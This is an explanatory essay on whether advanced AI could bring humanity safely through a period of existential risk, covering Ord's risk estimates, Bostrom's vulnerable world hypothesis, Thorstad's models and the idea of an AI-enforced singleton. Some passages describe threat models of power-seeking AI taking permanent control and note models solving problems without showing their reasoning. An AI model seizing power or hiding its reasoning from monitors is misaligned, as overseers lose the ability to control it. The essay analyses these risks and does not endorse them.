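# Could advanced AI help humanity through a period of technological danger?

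## What the period of peril is and what AI could do about it

Since 1945 humanity has had weapons that could wreck its civilisation, and biology and computing may yet produce worse ones. Some philosophers and scientists conclude that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, which will end either in safety or in disaster. Many of these writers rank advanced artificial intelligence among the gravest dangers, and some also expect it to end the period safely. Others doubt that it could. The dispute is partly about how capable AI will become, how soon, and whether anyone can control it. It is also about people, who would have to pay for the defences an AI designs, listen to its advice, or trust it with power.

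Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Whether such a system would help depends heavily on whether it is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its designers or users intend. An aligned AI can still do enormous harm if those people intend harm. Some writers use "aligned" to mean that an AI has good values, which is more demanding, and an argument that holds under one definition can fail under the other.

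### Existential risk and the "time of perils"

An existential risk, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of the definition covers disasters that people survive. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord lists an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described survivors on a ruined planet who remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that oppresses the whole world.

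A disaster would have to be very severe to count as an existential catastrophe. According to Ord, the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people without causing even a regional collapse of civilisation, so another disaster on that scale would probably not qualify.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for using permanence as the test, rather than the death toll alone, in 1984. He imagined one war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and another that kills everyone. As David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a philosophical critique of the field, recounts, Parfit thought the second war many times worse because it also prevents every later generation from existing. Not everyone accepts a definition that depends so much on the future. *Democratising Risk* calls the most popular definitions "techno-utopian" because they count a failure to realise some vast potential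 value as a catastrophe in itself.

The astronomer Carl Sagan named the period in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), where he sketched a sequence that might play out on many planets. Life evolves, intelligence follows, and then a species discovers laws of nature that let it save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Sagan thought humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, trace the general claim through Parfit, Sagan and Ord.

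A period of peril is a limited stretch of history in which existential risk is unusually high. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, distinguishes this concept from the hypothesis that we are living in such a period now. The hypothesis holds that risk is high and that it will fall a long way if humanity survives, though people tend to notice only the first claim. How far and how fast risk would fall is a question for formal models.

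Ord dates the start of the period to the atomic bomb, when the risks humans posed to themselves first exceeded the risks from nature. He opens with a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, US warships were dropping depth charges around a Soviet submarine, and its captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, the consent of those two officers would have been enough to fire it, but this one happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused.

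Ord calls the goal existential security, a lasting condition in which existential risk is very low. He doubts that the present period can last more than a handful of centuries. If his estimate of a one in six risk per century is right and the risk stays at that level, humanity's chance of surviving another ten centuries is about 16 per cent.

### Ord's estimates

The one-in-six figure is Ord's own 2020 judgement of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years. It breaks down roughly as follows.

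| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human making, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
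| Total | 1 in 6 |

Estimates of natural risk are the best supported. Ord explains why in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction in each of them, our chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. So the natural risk must be far lower than 1 per cent per century. We have no such track record for engineered viruses. A natural pathogen evolves to spread, and kills its host only so far as that helps it spread, whereas someone who designs a weapon may be trying to kill as many people as possible. This is the main reason Ord rates the risk from engineered pandemics so far above the risk from natural ones.

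He put the risk from AI at 10 per cent by multiplying two guesses. The first was a 50 per cent chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity within the century, which matched what both AI experts and the public said in surveys. The second was a 20 per cent chance that, if they did, humanity would lose control of its future. He would count that loss as an existential catastrophe even if people survived as something of interest to an AI pursuing its own goals.

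Ord says that each of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the risk from AI anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that he would not consider an estimate of 2 per cent a very different view. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, suspects that even a factor of three is too precise. MichaelA also points out that "unaligned AI" could include a system that seizes power for itself, one that tries to obey but blunders, or one that faithfully serves a tyrant, and Ord does not say which of these his one in ten covers.

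Earlier estimates were no more optimistic. *High risk, low reward* cites a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100, from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference. It also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave even odds of a civilisational collapse by the same date. But people who work on these questions read one another's work, so similar answers may reflect a shared starting point. Ord returned to the subject in 2024 in *The Precipice Revisited* but gave no new figures. He judged that climate risk had fallen, that nuclear risk had risen, and that the changes in pandemic and AI risk pointed in no clear direction.

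### Dangers that accumulate and dangers met once

A total risk estimate for the century combines two kinds of risk, and the difference between them matters a good deal for AI. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. For example, without any means of deflecting asteroids, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029 because there is one more year in which to be hit. Transition risk, sometimes called step risk, arises once, when the world passes from one condition to another. The usual example is the first deployment of a superintelligence. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

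With a state risk, every year of delay adds danger, so there is always a reason to deal with it soon. With a transition risk, the length of the wait does not matter in itself. Going slowly might help if people use the time to prepare, or it might achieve nothing. If a superintelligence could protect the world against state risks such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, postponing it would prolong exposure to them, but rushing it might make the transition itself more dangerous.

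### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Sagan's story gives little detail about what the dangerous technologies would look like. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes them by comparing invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, invariably or by default, the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not drawn one yet to luck, and notes that nobody knows how to put a ball back.

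Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far lower than existential catastrophe, so a world could be vulnerable in his sense without facing extinction.

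Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types. In Type-1, mass destruction becomes too easy. Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but this type of vulnerability would exist if it took only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city and impossible to deter. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. A harder method could also create this vulnerability if each use did more damage. A team of five who needed a year to build one small bomb might not threaten civilisation, but the same team working on a pathogen that could kill billions would.

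A Type-2a vulnerability arises when a technology gives powerful actors, even those who aren't fanatics, a strong incentive to do something devastating. During the Cold War, missile submarines were so hard to find that neither superpower could hope to disarm the other with a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have survived almost unharmed. Both sides would have known this, and the fear of being struck first could have been enough to start a war.

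In Type-2b, the damage comes from a great many people who each do a little. Bostrom's example is a version of global warming in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so ordinary driving and heating lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

Type-0 is an accident that nobody foresees. A physics experiment might set off a reaction that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. The calculated chance of this is negligible, but such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Nine years earlier, scientists had also relied on calculation to conclude that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

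Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In his picture, unlike Sagan's, the danger may never pass. A vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable, but for some technologies that may never happen, and the world would then stay vulnerable unless its political order changed. Bostrom's most general remedies are much stronger policing and global governance. He also recommends differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

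### Inventor, adviser, guardian

People who say AI could help propose quite different roles for it. The most familiar is inventing protections. The researcher Carl Shulman's list on the EA Forum of things that could end the period includes cheap and ubiquitous detection, barriers and sterilisation against biological threats. Early versions of such tools exist. Ord is enthusiastic about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can reveal a pathogen nobody has seen before. An AI that improved on this would need great scientific ability, but people would not need to trust it much because they could test the device before relying on it. The greater worry is who else uses the same AI, since a system that speeds up biology can also help an attacker.

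As an adviser, AI would help people decide what to do but leave the decision with them, so its advice would help only if they followed it. It would have to understand politics and consequences as well as science. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that systems that only answer questions worry him less than AI that acts in the world, because they are nothing like a rival species. But he warned that a system that chooses its answers for their effects, such as a high rating from the user, still has many of the problems of an agent with goals. Honesty matters more for an AI adviser than for an AI inventor, because a government cannot test a treaty in a laboratory before signing it.

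An AI guardian would monitor threats or enforce rules. Bostrom imagines a modest version, in which algorithms scan video from wearable cameras and pass anything suspicious to human officers. Shulman goes much further, listing aligned AI that blocks threats from misaligned AI, and AI police systems that enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. *High risk, low reward* mentions but sets aside the possibility that AI could put all of civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. A guardian would have to work almost without error while people tried to defeat it. It would also require by far the most trust, both in the machine and in whoever commands it, because a system strong enough to stop anyone might be impossible to remove.

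As of December 2026, AI can do much of the inventor's work. In 2024 Ord thought that language models might level off near human ability because they learn from human writing, but in some fields they have since gone further. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The same skills can be used for defence and attack. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that another Anthropic model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of a proposed US standard for digital signatures. The design had survived two years of expert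 review, while finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Grounds for trusting AI have not kept up with its abilities. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

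## How far and how fast risk would have to fall

Suppose AI brings better vaccines, safer software and one or two treaties, and existential risk halves. That would be a great achievement, but it wouldn't end the period of danger. If the risk fell from Ord's estimate of one in six per century to one in twelve, humanity's chance of surviving another ten centuries would rise from 16 per cent to about 42 per cent, but its chance of surviving a hundred centuries would still be only about one in 6,000.

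The best-known attempt to work out how far risk would have to fall is Thorstad's (2022) *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. Many philosophers believe that existential risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable because so many future lives are at stake. Thorstad argued that these beliefs are hard to reconcile unless risk will soon drop by a great deal. People who expect AI to end the danger can use Thorstad's models to see what it would have to accomplish.

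### The simple model

Thorstad starts from a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same existential risk, r. Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

Humanity then has a chance of 1 − r of getting through this century, a chance of (1 − r)² of getting through the next one as well, and so on. Multiplying each of these chances by v and adding them up gives the expected value of the world:

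v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth four centuries if r is 20 per cent, Thorstad's round number for a pessimist, and 999 centuries if r is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f without changing the risk in later centuries. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through secures this century's value, v, plus the same uncertain future as before, worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r, which equals fv because the r cancels out.

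Halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. The first action removes ten times as much risk, but it protects a much shorter future, because a world with 20 per cent risk per century will probably meet another disaster before long. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of a single century.

Pessimism about risk weakens the case for reducing it even more when reductions are measured in percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 0.005v if it is 20 per cent. *High risk, low reward* therefore claims that people who stress how dangerous the world is may have been supporting their opponents' case.

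An obvious objection is that future centuries could be far better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. *High risk, low reward* tests this by letting the value of each century grow. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, then a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth half as much as the present century when risk is 20 per cent per century, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950 times. Growth therefore raises the value of cutting risk in both cases, but far more when risk is low.

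Permanent reductions in risk are the most relevant to AI, because an AI guardian would be meant to provide one. Cutting risk by a fraction f in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the initial risk per century. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. The larger cut still leaves a risk of 2 per cent per century, at which a civilisation lasts about 5,000 years on average. A permanent cut of 99.9 per cent would be worth almost 5,000 centuries. Most of the gain comes from eliminating the last small part of the risk, which is probably the hardest part to eliminate.

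### A short period, then very low risk

Thorstad argues that one can plausibly believe both that risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value only if the high risk is temporary. His second model has N perilous centuries, each with risk r, followed by a safe era with a post-peril risk of r_l per century. Humanity reaches the safe era with probability (1 − r)^N. If r is 20 per cent, that probability is 64 per cent for two perilous centuries, 33 per cent for five, and 11 per cent for ten.

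By the same sum as before, the safe era is worth v(1 − r_l)/r_l to anyone who reaches it. Call this V_safe. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The part before the plus sign is what humanity gains during the perilous centuries, and it can never exceed fv. The part after it is the added chance of surviving this century (fr), multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries and by the value of the safe era. The action can have enormous value only if this second part is enormous.

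The table gives the results for a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, when the risk during the period of peril is 20 per cent per century.

| | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the safe era | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| Value if post-peril risk is 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Value if post-peril risk is 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
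| Value if post-peril risk is 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The accepted draft of *High risk, low reward* and the 2022 working paper before it contain the same error. A sentence in both gives a value of 160 centuries for a two-century period of peril and a post-peril risk of 0.1 per cent, but the formula and the table in each paper give 16. A value of 160 centuries requires a post-peril risk of 0.01 per cent, ten times lower than the sentence implies.

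Thorstad concludes from these numbers that the perilous period must be short and post-peril risk must be very low. Each extra perilous century reduces the value of the second part by about a fifth, so ten extra centuries roughly cancel out a tenfold drop in post-peril risk. *High risk, low reward* illustrates the need for a short period with a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long, happy life will follow, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. If it lasts a year, the person is almost certain to die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

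The second condition is severe, because the 0.01 per cent in the bottom row of the table is Ord's estimate for natural risks alone. To reach it, humanity would have to remove practically all the danger it has created, leaving only natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes. To get any lower, it would have to reduce natural risks as well.

Pessimists need a reason to expect such a drop. They think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, but future technology will be more powerful still, so on the face of it, risk should go up by the same reasoning. Thorstad considers three things that might reverse the trend and finds none of them sufficient. One is Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety. Another is that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at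 least a twentieth of the world's people, so a world government would protect at most about twenty times as many people as they do and have at most twenty times their reason to care about existential risk. He thinks the pessimist needs a far larger increase than this.

The last of the three is space settlement. A colony on Mars would protect humanity against asteroids, but these contribute almost nothing to the pessimist's total risk. It would do much less against an engineered virus that someone could carry there, or against a superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth. Settlements around other stars might give real protection because of their distance, but only after many millennia, when the period of peril is supposed to be long over.

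Thorstad covers AI only in a footnote, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. That is reasonable, but it means his critique doesn't address the route many of his opponents care about most. If he is right about the other three routes, their case depends even more on AI.

### What AI would change

AI could change all three quantities. It could shorten the period by inventing in decades protections that would otherwise take centuries. It could lower post-peril risk, for example by watching for new threats indefinitely. It could also raise the risk during the period, and in Ord's estimates AI already accounts for more than half of the total risk.

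The model shows roughly how these effects trade off. Suppose that without AI the period would last five centuries, with a 20 per cent risk in each, giving humanity a 33 per cent chance of getting through. If AI cut the period to two centuries, it could more than double the risk in each, to almost 43 per cent, without lowering that chance. On these numbers, even quite dangerous AI could be worth having, provided that it did end the period.

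But AI might shorten the dangerous period without reducing risk as far. If risk takes five centuries to fall to 0.01 per cent without AI, but falls to 1 per cent after two centuries with it, the slower world is worth about 3,279 centuries and the faster one about 65. The faster world, however, has a 62 per cent chance of surviving the next five centuries, against 33 per cent for the slower one. Someone who cares mostly about the next few generations would choose the faster world, while someone who gives equal weight to people a million years from now would choose the slower one.

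The model also fits AI awkwardly because it assumes the same risk every century, as if all danger were state risk. Much of the danger from AI may be transition risk. If the only threat to humanity were the first deployment of superintelligence, and this had a 50 per cent chance of going well but nobody knew when it would happen, the risk in any one century might look moderate for a very long time. A reader of the table would then conclude that the period of peril was hopelessly long, even though humanity had an even chance of a practically unlimited future.

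### Must post-peril risk stay constant?

In the EA Forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a reader objected that the paper's argument depends heavily on assuming that risk stays constant after the perilous period. Any constant risk, however small, eventually leads to extinction. At 0.01 per cent per century, the chance of lasting ten billion years is effectively zero. The reader found this absurd, arguing that a civilisation spread over many places, in which nearly everyone wants to stay alive, should become harder to destroy as it grows, and that engineers have already cut the failure rates of aeroplanes and computers enormously.

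The reader allowed an exception for worlds in which a single person can destroy everything, a case much like Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability. In those worlds, risk rises as the population grows.

Thorstad replied that risk would have to keep falling for ever, and fast enough. He is right mathematically, because humanity has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total. If risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every century, the total is finite, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent. If instead risk falls to a half of its starting level in the second century, a third in the third and a quarter in the fourth, and so on, the total grows without limit, and eventual extinction is certain. So even if AI made every century safer than the last, humanity's chance of lasting indefinitely would depend on how quickly risk fell.

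The same reader thought that Thorstad had set the value of a safe century much too low. A future century might be worth more than a billion times the present one if its value is measured by how much of the sun's energy humanity could use. On that assumption, the numbers for a short period of peril would be enormous even in the top row of the table. This is a fair point about the value of the future, but it doesn't affect how likely humanity is to reach it.

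Others in the discussion debated whether it is odd to expect risk to rise and then fall. One commenter reasoned that risk must have been low for most of history, or we wouldn't be here, so if it is high now, it will either stay high or fall, and neither is obviously stranger. Another replied that the claim Thorstad criticizes is narrower, since it requires risk to fall both soon and very far, and that risk could also swing up and down or drift at random. The first commenter conceded that they had overlooked the swings. The second added that it makes little sense to guess how risk will change without looking at the technologies that cause it. That seems right, since we can't learn from past levels of risk whether AI will be able to stop a pandemic.

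### Eighteen premises

In a 2023 report, David Bernard of the research organisation Rethink Priorities addressed the part that Thorstad had left out. He identified eighteen premises that would have to be true for aligned AI to end the period of peril and for work on existential risk to be overwhelmingly valuable as a result.

The first six say that risk is high now. Five of these come from a report by Joe Carlsmith on AI that seeks power: people will be able to build such systems, will have strong reasons to use them, will find aligned ones much harder to build than misaligned ones, will deploy some that seek power, and will permanently lose control to them. The sixth is that other dangers are serious but won't finish humanity off before aligned AI arrives. The next five say what AI must achieve:

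7. Aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
8. It also removes the risk from misaligned AI.
9. It stays aligned indefinitely.
10. Bad actors never get control of an AI that simply does what its developers intend.
11. No unknown danger remains that would strike before anyone had a plan for it.

Premises 12 to 16 concern whether the future will be large and good. They require that AI produce a lot of value, that the lives of humans, animals and digital minds go well enough, and that hostile aliens stay away. The last two premises are the moral claims that value adds up across lives and that future lives count for nearly as much as present ones.

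Bernard's discussion of premise 7 shows that this single line covers several problems. If biology turns out to favour attackers, AI would have to stop people from using biological weapons, which might take more surveillance than the public would accept. Supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts may be beyond anyone's power to prevent, and war between great powers could be harder still. Developers might also have to give up some capability to keep an AI aligned, which would leave it less able to deal with the other risks.

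In a footnote, Rethink Priorities supposes that all eighteen premises are necessary and independent of one another. If each is 50 per cent likely, the chance that all of them hold is one half to the power of eighteen, or 0.00038 per cent. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. At 75 per cent each it is 0.56 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it would be 15 per cent.

Bernard doesn't present these as serious estimates. He says that the premises do not form a logical argument and that some may be unnecessary, and he names the standard objection to such calculations, the "multiple stage fallacy". People who break a claim into many steps tend to give each step a middling probability, forgetting that later steps are often much more likely if the earlier ones are true. For example, an AI able to prevent engineered pandemics and nuclear wars (premise 7) could probably also hold off a misaligned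 rival (premise 8). If premise 7 has a 50 per cent chance, and premise 8 has a 90 per cent chance given premise 7, the chance of both is 45 per cent. Giving each premise 50 per cent and multiplying would produce only 25 per cent.

Several of the eighteen premises also have little to do with whether AI can bring humanity through safely. Someone can reject the moral premises and still want to know whether AI would prevent a catastrophe. If the third premise were wrong and aligned AI were easy to build, risk today would be lower than Bernard assumes, which would weaken his case, but AI would be more likely to help. The five numbered premises matter most here. Treated as independent, they give a joint probability of 3 per cent if each has even odds and 59 per cent if each is 90 per cent likely. That range is too wide to settle anything, but all of it is far above the 0.00038 per cent that eighteen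 independent premises give at even odds.

Shulman responds to this kind of scepticism by arguing that nobody needs to be sure humanity will reach safety. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Time of perils*, he expects the period to last only a few centuries, because several technologies together will bring risk close to zero. In a passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, he adds that if humanity is more than 50 per cent likely to reach such a robust state, its life expectancy is almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if it were certain to. For instance, if a safe civilisation would last a million centuries on average, a 50 per cent chance of reaching safety still gives a life expectancy of about 500,000 centuries.

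The same logic applies to uncertainty about how safe the safe era would be. Suppose post-peril risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The safe era is then worth either 99 or 9,999 centuries, an average of 5,049. Averaging the two risks first and putting 0.505 per cent into the formula would wrongly give 197 centuries. Nearly all of the expected value comes from the safer possibility, so a fair chance of very low risk can meet Thorstad's second condition.

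This reply is arithmetically correct, but it works only if the chance of reaching safety is substantial. If the chance were 0.00038 per cent, a safe era of a million centuries would add only about four centuries to life expectancy, roughly what the simple model gives for a world stuck at 20 per cent risk for ever. Shulman and the sceptics disagree about what AI and other technologies can do, and a formula can't settle that. A civilisation can also have a long life expectancy and still face a large risk of being destroyed fairly soon, because even a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million centuries raises the average to about half a million.

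### Going through the danger twice

In all of these models the period of peril ends only once. But a war or pandemic could wreck civilisation after advanced AI had arrived, and leave survivors. Their descendants might have to rebuild industry, then develop and align AI again. Arepo (2023), in *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, allows for this by separating the present period of peril, to which humanity can never return, from any later ones, which might be more or less dangerous. Arepo, a forum writer, assumes that survivors would almost certainly recover, so the main danger is what they would face afterwards.

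Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe the first time through the dangerous period, and let q be the chance that humanity, if it survives, later suffers a collapse severe enough to make it start again. If the second attempt is as dangerous as the first, the total risk over both is p + (1 − p)qp. If p is Ord's one in six and q is 10 per cent, the possibility of a second attempt raises the total from 16.7 to about 18 per cent.

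Collapses could also happen repeatedly. If each one returns humanity to its starting point, the eventual chance of catastrophe, E, satisfies E = p + (1 − p)qE, which gives E = p/[1 − (1 − p)q]. E is close to the two-attempt figure when q is 10 per cent, and is 29 per cent when q is 50 per cent.

Collapses add only modestly to the total risk unless they are common, but they change which dangers matter. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at only one in 1,000. If there is a 3 per cent chance that a nuclear war after the arrival of advanced AI forces humanity to start again, and the second attempt carries a one in six existential risk, this adds about 0.4 percentage points of existential risk, four times Ord's figure. So an AI that prevented extinction but allowed occasional collapses would not have ended the period of peril.

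Much depends on what the survivors of a collapse would keep. Hard drives and chips decay within decades if nobody maintains them. Few people know how to align an advanced AI, and a collapse could easily kill most of them. But digital files are easy to copy, and books last for centuries. People who knew that their ancestors had built such machines would have strong reason to look for the instructions.

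It also depends on what kind of uncertainty p describes. Suppose experts give an alignment method a 90 per cent chance of working. If the 90 per cent reflects luck, like the roll of a ten-sided die, every new attempt is as dangerous as the last. But if it reflects ignorance about whether the method works at all, one success shows that it does, and descendants who recovered the method could reuse it with little risk. Engineered pandemics are more like the die, because each new pathogen and each new person willing to release it brings another chance of disaster.

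## The view that aligned superintelligence would end the danger

If each new pathogen brings another chance of catastrophe, lasting safety requires something that can cope with every one, including those nobody planned for. Several writers think a superintelligence could do this, and some doubt that anything else will do it in time.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help solve. It would do research better than any person, and possibly better than all people together, so it would probably soon develop any technology we can foresee. His examples include an end to ageing and disease, and weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power". It would also be better than us at working out which policies lead to which results.

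The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an even larger claim in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He thought that "Friendly AI", combined with molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), could presumably solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or by creative thinking. His term "Friendly AI" is closer to AI with good values than to AI that does as it is told. He warned against imagining too little. Instead of curing only cancer, such an AI might make living cells programmable and get rid of disease in general.

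In a 2023 passage that Rethink Priorities quotes, the blogger Scott Alexander expected a future without AI to be "short and grim". He thought humanity would most likely kill itself with synthetic biology, and that if it didn't, stagnation, rising totalitarianism and falling birth rates would gradually weaken civilisation. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, and the chance that a world without it ends up dead or in steep decline within a century at more than 50 per cent. He still thought short, well-chosen pauses could make AI safer without adding much risk, because the other dangers would take a few generations to become critical.

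### How it would work

Shulman gave seven reasons for his forecast that risk will fall close to zero, and *Time of perils* reproduces them. Five don't mention AI:

- Wealth and technology protect people against natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation protect them against biological threats.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war can survive the nuclear winter.
- Cheap local production lets industry regrow after a disruption.
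- Space colonies survive local disasters.

The other two are aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI, and advanced technology that keeps policies stable, with AI police as the enforcers.

AI matters to the first five because somebody has to invent them and make them cheap before the disaster arrives. Faster science is therefore the first step, but it also gives attackers new tools, so someone has to watch for misuse.

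Watching everyone used to be unaffordable. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) estimates what it might cost using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. In 2022, about $10 an hour rented computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. Running one such machine day and night for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, some seven times world economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. A decade at the faster rate would cut the annual cost to about $2.3 trillion, close to world military spending in 2022, while a decade at the slower rate would still leave it above the whole world's 2022 output. The researchers also expect AI to make the world far richer, and they doubt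 that anyone would need to watch people this closely.

Surveillance achieves little unless someone acts on what it finds. Countries already have treaties against terrible weapons, but no country can be sure the others will comply. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design an AI that embodies a compromise between them, then give it the military means to enforce the deal. Each side would have to trust a machine it had helped to build, which may be easier than trusting an enemy's promises.

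The enforcer would also have to stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. This is harder than guarding against terrorists, because an AI may not understand what a much more capable AI is doing. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that the enforcer might have to stay at the forefront of AI, possibly by forbidding everyone else to build anything better. Rethink Priorities asks what freedoms people would have to give up for this protection, and at what point the loss of freedom would become unacceptable.

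### The singleton

An authority that enforces treaties on every country and forbids rival AI comes close to being a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and has effective control over major matters such as taxation and the division of territory.

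A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code so widely shared and enforced that everyone's actions fit together. According to the EA Forum, which traces the idea through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), humanity would have to behave roughly like a coherent agent for a singleton to exist. A superintelligent machine in this role might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions, such as security, and leaving everything else to people.

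All singletons can solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, for example, every country might prefer that nobody build the weapon, yet each builds it because the others might. Bostrom thinks some such problems may be unsolvable while the world has many independent powers at the top. If so, and if the weapon is destructive enough, humanity needs a singleton to survive.

Most of the items on Shulman's list weaken the case for a singleton, or supreme authority. If people have good filters, local factories and distant colonies, no single attack can kill everyone, and they can manage without a singleton. So the need for one depends largely on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether new technology makes attack or protection cheaper and more effective. Someone who expects technology to favour protection has little reason to accept the dangers of a singleton.

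Those dangers are serious, and Bostrom describes them himself. When a country ruins its economy today, competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas arrive from abroad. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, because there would be nowhere outside its control. Trying to create one by force against well-armed rivals could also be very dangerous. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. Societies have grown from bands to nation states and international bodies, and better surveillance and AI might continue this trend. Cryptography, however, could make central control harder.

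### Keeping an order in place for millions of years

Governments are short-lived compared with the timescales in the models above. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. *AGI and Lock-in* lists the usual reasons why regimes change: foreigners invade, leaders die, new technology changes what people value, and soldiers or subjects rebel. AGI might weaken each of these causes. A single world authority has no foreign enemies, software doesn't age, and loyal AI could replace the soldiers who might have joined a coup.

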